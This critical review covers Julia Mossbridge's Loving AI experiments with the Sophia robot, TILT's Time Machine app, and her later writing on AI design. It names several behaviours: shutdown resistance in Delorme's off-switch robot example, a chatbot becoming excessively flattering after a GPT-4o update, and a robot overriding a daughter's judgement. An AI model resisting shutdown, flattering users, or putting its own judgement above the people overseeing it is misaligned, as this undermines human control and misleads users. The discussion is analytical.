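The first experiment had 26 participants, 16 of whom spoke English as a second language. It was under way at Hong Kong Polytechnic University in the autumn of 2017, so it may include the pilot's ten people, although Mossbridge described those volunteers as unpaid and the 26 received 40 Hong Kong dollars (about US$5) each. If the groups overlap, the experiment does not independently confirm the pilot. Each conversation lasted about 15 minutes, without emotion detection.

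The second experiment took place at Sofia University in June 2018. The conversations lasted 25 minutes, and results came from 35 people. Some talked with Sophia and some with an animated avatar on a laptop. The rest heard only the voice, with the laptop screen black. All three versions used the same voice and dialogue software.

The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

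| Measure | Experiment 1 (26 people) | Experiment 2 (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Love | rose (p < 0.002) | rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | rose (p < 0.02) | rose (p < 0.008) |
| Pleasant mood | rose (p < 0.005) | no significant change (p > 0.65, or p > 0.20 without one outlier) |
| Arousal | no significant change (p > 0.40) | no significant change (p > 0.35) |
| Heart-rate variability | rose (p < 0.02) | not reported |
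| Detected anger | not measured | fell (p < 0.000002) |
| Detected disgust | not measured | fell (p < 0.03) |
| Detected sadness | not measured | rose (p < 0.005) |

Mossbridge and colleagues do not report the size of the gains, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If the tests were two-sided and the exact p-values were just under the reported limits, love rose by about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual changes in the first experiment and about 0.3 in the second. Unconditional love rose by about 0.5 in both. These are moderate changes, and nobody measured how long they lasted.

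The paper interprets the rise in heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, as a sign of lower mental effort. Slow breathing also increases it, and sitting quietly for a while can too, so the rise could have occurred without the robot.

The team's view of arousal changed between the two reports. In 2017 Goertzel and colleagues welcomed the lack of change, because if everything had improved they would have worried that participants were saying what the researchers wanted to hear. In 2018 the team listed a fall in arousal among its hypotheses and counted the lack of a significant fall as a failed prediction. The team was honest to admit the failure, but its two interpretations of the same result conflict, and it is unclear when it settled on its predictions.

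The rise in sadness is harder to interpret. The researchers compared the happiness and sadness detected when participants opened their eyes after the second meditation with earlier levels. Together these two changes accounted for 31% of the variation in how much people's loving feelings increased (r² = 0.311, p < 0.003). People who looked sadder and less happy tended to report larger gains in love. Perhaps they were moved, which can look like sadness. Or the network may have mistaken the slack, lowered face of someone coming out of meditation for a sad one.

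The paper reports no overall rise in detected happiness, and the improvement in pleasant mood was significant only in the first experiment. Hanson Robotics, however, wrote in *The Making of Sophia* that participants had "higher levels of happiness" after meeting the robot.

### Did the robot cause the change?

Mossbridge and colleagues conclude that the effects were "due to the technology itself, rather than response bias or experimenter style", but their evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. Both experiments measured the same people before and after, with no untreated group. Participants may have felt better because they had settled in, someone was taking an interest in them, or they had meditated. Meditation is the most obvious alternative, since the researchers chose the exercises because people had reported that they lead to self-transcendence.

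Participants could also easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, even though the team did not tell them that the conversation concerned self-transcendence. Mossbridge stresses that the robot never mentioned love in the pilot, but the questionnaires asked the same questions about love before and after participants talked to the kind robot.

The voice-only group is the best evidence against the explanation that meditation or a wish to please raised the scores. These people answered the same questions and heard the same voice lead the exercises, so either cause should have raised their scores too. Their love scores stayed flat, and their unconditional love scores barely rose. Unconditional love scores rose significantly with the robot (p < 0.05), and the rise with the animated avatar was close to significant (p < 0.07). The increase in love scores was not significant with either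 the robot or the avatar.

This is a reasonable way to test the idea, but the groups were very small. The paper does not give their sizes, though its regression figures imply about 14 people with the robot, 11 with the avatar and 10 with the voice. It also does not mention random assignment. The researchers tested each group separately and reported no direct comparison of the groups' gains, which is needed to show that the groups differ. For example, if one group gained 0.7 points on average and another 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.3, only the first gain would be significant. But the difference of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.42, so it could easily be chance.

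The prediction was also vague. The authors had expected that "some" of their hypotheses would hold with eye contact and not without it. With several outcomes and only about ten people hearing the voice alone, at least one hypothesis was likely to fit that pattern even if seeing the robot made no difference.

They also point out that the facial changes predicted gains in love for the robot (r² = 0.482) and the avatar (r² = 0.713), but not for the voice (r² = 0.048). This is some evidence that the questionnaire answers reflected more than politeness, since few people would think to adjust their faces to match their later answers. It is weaker evidence about what caused the gains, because a person deeply affected by a meditation might have the same expression whether a robot, a teacher or a recording had led it.

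To measure mirroring, the researchers compared video of the participants' expressions with video of the robot's or avatar's. How closely each of the seven emotions matched predicted the change in pleasant mood (r² = 0.676, p < 0.008). With only 25 people, seven unrelated measures would explain 29% of the variation on average by chance. The p-value takes this into account, so there may be a real association, but it is probably weaker than the r² suggests. People's mood improved more when the robot or avatar matched their surprise and less when it matched their fear, so a machine that imitates every expression may not be the best design.

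A stronger experiment would randomly assign a few hundred people to Sophia with mirroring, Sophia without it, or a recording of the same meditation. Comparing the two Sophia groups would isolate the effect of mirroring, which was the main use of the emotion-detecting AI. Comparing Sophia with the recording would show whether the robot added anything to the exercises. Even these results would be weak evidence about present-day chatbots, because the dialogue in these studies came from hand-written rules rather than a large language model.

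### The XPRIZE entry and Lia

The team entered Loving AI in the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for uses of AI that tackle major human problems. More than 150 teams registered at the start, and 59 went on to the second round. Loving AI was among those 59 in August 2018, according to Stone. It was not one of the three finalists, which XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues* lists as Aifred Health, Marinus Analytics and Zzapp Malaria.

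By 2018 Mossbridge and Monroe were also working through a company called Lia, Inc., in Sebastopol, California. The AGI Podcast described Loving AI at about that time as a collaboration between Lia, SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics, without mentioning IONS. It is unclear what became of Lia. The biography accompanying Byford and Mossbridge's podcast episode *Emotional and loving AI with Julia Mossbridge* (May 2019) still lists Loving AI among her current projects but does not include Lia among her posts.

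Mossbridge and some former members of the team later built a web app in which two people look at each other while a two-minute recording guides them towards unconditional love. She told Buddha at the Gas Pump that they had decided "to cut the AI out of it entirely".

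## The Institute for Love and Time and later proposals about AI

The Institute for Love and Time (TILT) is a nonprofit that builds self-guided mental-health software, and its main product does not depend on AI. The Stimson Center calls Mossbridge TILT's co-founder, while Vail Symposium calls her the founder. TILT was operating by November 2021, when its team published a test of an app called Time Machine. The Optimist Daily (2022) reported that TILT wanted to give people recovering from trauma or addiction "non-addictive" tools they could use on their own.

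In slides for a talk on love and technology, TILT argued that unconditional love is good only for healing and that nobody can restrict access to it, "so there is no money in it". The Bial Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation have funded Mossbridge, but it is unclear from her biography whether either supported TILT.

In May 2026 Mossbridge told Buddha at the Gas Pump that she had recently stopped chairing the board of the organisation, by then renamed Applied Love Labs, and become its chief science officer. Catherine Geanuracos was interim chair.

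### The Time Machine app

Time Machine is an audio journal that runs in a web browser. In the version TILT tested, the user records a message of up to a minute to their past and future selves. The next day, the app plays it back and prompts them to listen with love for themselves. For example, someone dreading a job interview might speak as their self of next week, after the interview has gone well. Users of the public version begin by rating their wellbeing and hopefulness, according to Mindful's *New Program Helps You Time Travel to Heal Your Relationship*. The public version also has a "Community Garden", where people record a hope, sometimes as if it had already come true, for others to hear.

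Counsellors already used similar exercises, such as letters from a wiser future self. These exercises rely on memory and imagination, so the app could work even if precognition does not exist.

TILT chose a website over a phone app partly because prisoners are more likely to have internet access than mobile apps. Amber Williams, the project's design lead, later took Time Machine to 13 men in a mental-health programme at Cook County Jail in Chicago. They met weekly and shared one device, so four men at a time split the one-minute recording, taking 15 seconds each. After six weeks they asked for two more weeks. Mossbridge recalls that many were struck by hearing their own voices from a week earlier, because it showed them that they continued through time and could be loved. She gave no measurements of how the men fared. Eric Smith, the organisation's executive director, has since been developing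 the app with Native American communities.

### The pilot study

The team that built the app also ran its published test, and there appears to be no independent one. For *Smartphone Time Machine* (2021), Mossbridge, Johnson and colleagues enrolled 104 people, most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, online applicants had to report childhood adversity or belong to a group such as disabled people, veterans or former prisoners. Ninety-seven people finished, and the analysis covers 96 because a technical error lost one person's data. Each earned $180 for three to four hours in total.

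Everyone first joined a 90-minute video call that included a guided meditation on being loved by their future self. The software then randomly assigned 52 people to spend five days making recordings and the next five listening to staff read inspirational quotes. The other 44 did the tasks in the opposite order. Ten days of optional use followed.

Participants answered the same questions on days 2, 8, 14 and 25. One set measured how far their thinking about time was from a supposed ideal, using four scores from 1 to 5: negative thoughts about the past (PN), positive thoughts about the past (PP), fatalism about the present (PF) and thoughts about the future (F). The distance is

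D = √[(1 − PN)² + (5 − PP)² + (1 − PF)² + (5 − F)²]

Results could range from 0, for a person with the ideal scores, to 8, the worst possible, and someone with a 3 on everything would get 4. The average fell from 3.43 to 3.06. The other measures were physical symptoms of stress, a single question about overall wellbeing, and unconditional love towards oneself, other people, animals and the device showing the survey.

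All four measures improved significantly over the study. The table shows the average change in each group, as a fraction of the whole scale for every measure except time perspective.

| Measure | Recording first, by day 8 | Quotes first, by day 8 | Recording first, by day 25 | Quotes first, by day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ideal time perspective (lower is better) | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.56 | −0.15 |
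| Stress symptoms (lower is better) | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Unconditional love | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Overall wellbeing | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.10 |

The day 8 figures are more useful for judging the recordings, because by then one group had only made recordings and the other had only heard quotes. All four averages favour the recordings, but the paper doesn't test whether these early differences could be due to chance. It instead compares the groups on day 25, when everyone had done both tasks. Only time perspective had improved significantly more in the group that recorded first (p < 0.016), and that result narrowly misses the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that would account for testing four measures.

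Participants also knew that the researchers cared most about the recordings, and they learned which task they would do first before answering the first survey. This may have made some of them answer more or less hopefully. Because both groups had the meditation, the payment and the attention of a friendly team, the study can't show how much of the general improvement came from the app. Mossbridge and colleagues acknowledge that a placebo effect is possible, though they think the recordings caused the gains. They note that people who used the app more during the optional days improved more in time perspective and wellbeing, but people who were already feeling better may have been keener to log in.

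In the paper's most striking result, overall wellbeing rose by 16% of the scale among people who reported more childhood adversity, and by 8% among the rest. The team had predicted the opposite, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved on the other three measures, so the result needs a second study before anyone relies on it. The study measured past adversity, not symptoms of trauma, so it doesn't support TILT's statement that "we know that unconditional love and mental time travel heal trauma".

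Ninety-two of the 96 participants said they would use an improved version of the app, and 86 used it at least once during the unpaid days. One of the four who declined said it wasn't "powerful enough to deal with the issues I have in my life".

### Loving machines and machines that help people love

The Loving AI project had combined two aims that need separate arguments. The first was to create an AI that loves people, which would be a proposal about safety. The second was to create an AI that helps people feel loved, which is closer to what TILT does without AI. The Sophia experiments tested only the second aim, and Mossbridge later wrote that the robot probably had no experience of love.

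Delorme (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, argues for the first aim with the example of a cleaning robot that has an off switch. If the robot values only housework, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch, since it can't clean when it is off. If its programmers reward it for being switched off, it may press the switch itself as soon as it starts. They could make it indifferent to being switched off, but Delorme expects that self-replicating machines would not pass this trait on, because it doesn't help their "offspring". A robot that loved people unconditionally would accept being switched off whenever it realised it was unreliable or people saw danger.

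The difficult case is a robot that is wrong and doesn't realise it. Suppose it believes that an elderly man will fall if it lets go of his arm, while his daughter can see that its grip is hurting him. Love gives the robot a reason to keep holding on. To let go, it would have to trust her judgement over its own, and programmers would have to build in that trait separately from love.

Delorme hopes to avoid putting human ethics into the machine, because moral concepts are vague. He suggests that unconditional love might amount to the belief that "all is one", which an AI could hold as a fact rather than a goal. But a utility function has to rank outcomes, and a fact alone doesn't do that. An AI could believe that everything is one and still have no reason to prefer a healthy child to a clean floor. Delorme says it is an open question whether anyone can program unconditional love.

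Conflicts between people raise a similar problem. When Baer interviewed Mossbridge in 2017, she compared a case in which something loving for one person harms another to a driverless car that must endanger either its passenger or a pedestrian. "We don't know the answer either," she admitted, adding that such cases almost never come up. That last claim is hard to accept, because ordinary conflicts of interest are common even if fatal dilemmas are rare. If a landlord and a tenant both ask the same AI for help with a dispute over a broken boiler, wanting the greatest fulfilment for both doesn't determine who should pay for it.

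By 2023 Mossbridge was putting more emphasis on the people who make and use AI. She argued that humanity should become more emotionally intelligent before building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). The argument has some force, since a system that obeyed its owners perfectly would carry out their harmful instructions as well as their good ones. But as a policy it would require a way to tell when people had become emotionally intelligent enough, and a reason for competing companies to wait.

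### Ten design choices

In *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach*, Mossbridge (2024) tries to make designers' hidden assumptions explicit. For example, a team that has never worked with robots may never consider giving its AI a body. The paper lists ten design choices, each with two options numbered 0 and 1. Each choice is assigned a different power of two, and adding the powers for the choices set to 1 gives each of the 1,024 possible combinations its own number.

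The table applies the scheme to Mossbridge's main example, a program that shuffles songs for a music-streaming service, and to most language models of early 2024.

| Value | Option 0 | Option 1 | Song shuffler | Most language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | collaborative | competitive | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | decentralised | centralised | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | learns from other AIs | isolated | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | develops human potential | does not | 1 | 0 |
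| 16 | emotionally expressive | emotionally inert | 1 | 0 |
| 32 | culturally flexible | monoculture | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | embodied | not embodied | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | nonlocal access | no nonlocal access | 1 | 0 |
| 256 | allows serendipity | does not | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | sentient | not sentient | 1 | 1 |

The song shuffler is System-734 (512 + 128 + 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2), and most language models are System-582 (512 + 64 + 4 + 2). The number for language models depends on "nonlocal access", Mossbridge's term for an AI somehow obtaining or sending information from outside its own place and time, such as knowledge of future events. She expects most designers to assume that AI lacks this ability. She assumes the same for the song shuffler to avoid an argument, though she thinks the assumption is probably wrong. She allows that language models may have the ability. If they were assumed to lack it, they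 would be System-710 (582 + 128), which is the safer label while even human precognition is in dispute.

The choice between "collaborative" and "competitive" causes a more practical difficulty. Mossbridge defines a competitive system as one that doesn't learn from people after its release. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays would be competitive if its makers never updated it, even if it competed with nobody. She counts systems trained on human feedback as collaborative, but much of that training takes place before release. If a language model then stays fixed, it would be competitive by her definition, and 582 would change to 583.

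Mossbridge acknowledges that the choices overlap and are not truly binary. The scheme is most useful as a checklist, because reading the numbers as a scale can be misleading. System-511 and System-512, for example, differ on all ten choices. System-0, for which every answer is 0, would be a sentient, embodied AI that collaborates with people and helps them grow. Mossbridge knew of no existing example, and she considers finding the best design for each purpose more important than whether System-0 would be beneficial.

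### AI as a learning partner

Mossbridge wrote her other 2024 paper, *Shifting the Human-AI Relationship*, with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. She argues that people treat AI as a "service animal" and should treat it more like a student who is learning about humanity. She expects a "third mind" to emerge when a person and an AI work together, much as fungi and plant roots exchange nutrients that neither could get alone. The AI would need models of its own mind, its partner's mind and this shared mind.

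The paper supports the idea that respect improves an AI's work by citing the Pygmalion effect, in which pupils do better when their teachers expect more of them. A user who expects more of an AI may well write fuller instructions and get better answers. But the paper has no evidence that high expectations affect a language model in any way comparable to how they can affect a pupil, who may gain confidence and study harder.

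The paper credits GPT-4o alone with six design suggestions. They include a dashboard of what the AI has learned, a conversation after each task about how it went, and a more personal style that signals curiosity. GPT-4o also suggested that an AI should admit mistakes and uncertainty, which would be useful whether or not users saw it as a partner. The dashboard would help only if the AI really learned. If it produced a pleasant summary and then forgot the conversation, users would wrongly believe they were teaching it.

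Mossbridge writes in the paper that ethical frameworks may work less well for people than "genuine emotional connections with AI", because a relationship tends to be healthier when people like the AI and feel good using it. She argues that such connections should protect both AI and people from exploitation, since an AI that regards its partner as a source of learning would be less likely to exploit them. She reports no experiment that tests this.

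Part of the claim is plausible. People often ignore rules they don't care about, and someone who likes an AI may be more patient in correcting it. The claim is much less convincing as protection for the user, because people can like a system for reasons unrelated to how well it serves them, such as flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Mossbridge had written with, within days of releasing it because the update had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

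Liking a chatbot is equally poor protection against becoming dependent on it. Someone who talks to one every evening may enjoy each conversation while seeing less of their friends, and being fond of the chatbot would not help them notice. Their fondness could also make them easier to persuade, because people tend to check a friend's advice less carefully than a stranger's.

Mossbridge's team used emotional mirroring with Sophia. A company could use the same technique to sell subscriptions, and the user might feel just as understood. A rule about what the company may do with the user's trust would protect that user. TILT's promise of "non-addictive" tools is such a rule, because it limits how far a designer may go in making people want to come back. Emotional connection might make people more willing to follow such rules, but it can't replace them.

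### The 2026 interview and the Synapse conference

In her conversation with Buddha at the Gas Pump, Mossbridge described AI as a mirror. When a listener asked whether AI might lead people away from eating animals, she called the hope naive because she thinks AI will do "exactly what we ask it to do". She said AI would follow if most people decided against eating meat. She also said that image generators that draw a white man when asked for a person only reflect a bias already present on the internet. However, developers partly determine what AI reflects, because they decide which material a model learns from and which answers to reward.

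This view connects the two aims of Loving AI. If AI learns from how people behave, helping people to love better should also give AI better examples. Applied Love Labs offers a chatbot called Student of Humanity that mostly asks questions, to help users connect with their intuition and experience. Mossbridge hopes that with users all over the world, the chatbot could learn what being a person is like and represent humanity better than internet text does. This would require collecting users' answers, with their consent, and training a model on them.

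She was also helping to organise the Synapse, a women's conference on AI, consciousness, cognitive science and robotics. She argues that building AI means shaping minds, which has largely been the work of mothers, yet AI researchers are mostly men. She is nevertheless wary of the popular proposal to give AI "motherly love", since many people have mixed feelings about their mothers and might turn against a machine that reminded them of a mother.

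Another motive was the influence of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who had funded some research in these fields. In the released Epstein files, Mossbridge found messages mocking her and one in which Epstein complained about the women on a list of speakers for an AI conference. She believes his attitude set the fields back by decades, although a handful of messages is not enough evidence of damage on that scale. In May 2026 the organisers of the Synapse were still looking for donors and taking applications to attend.
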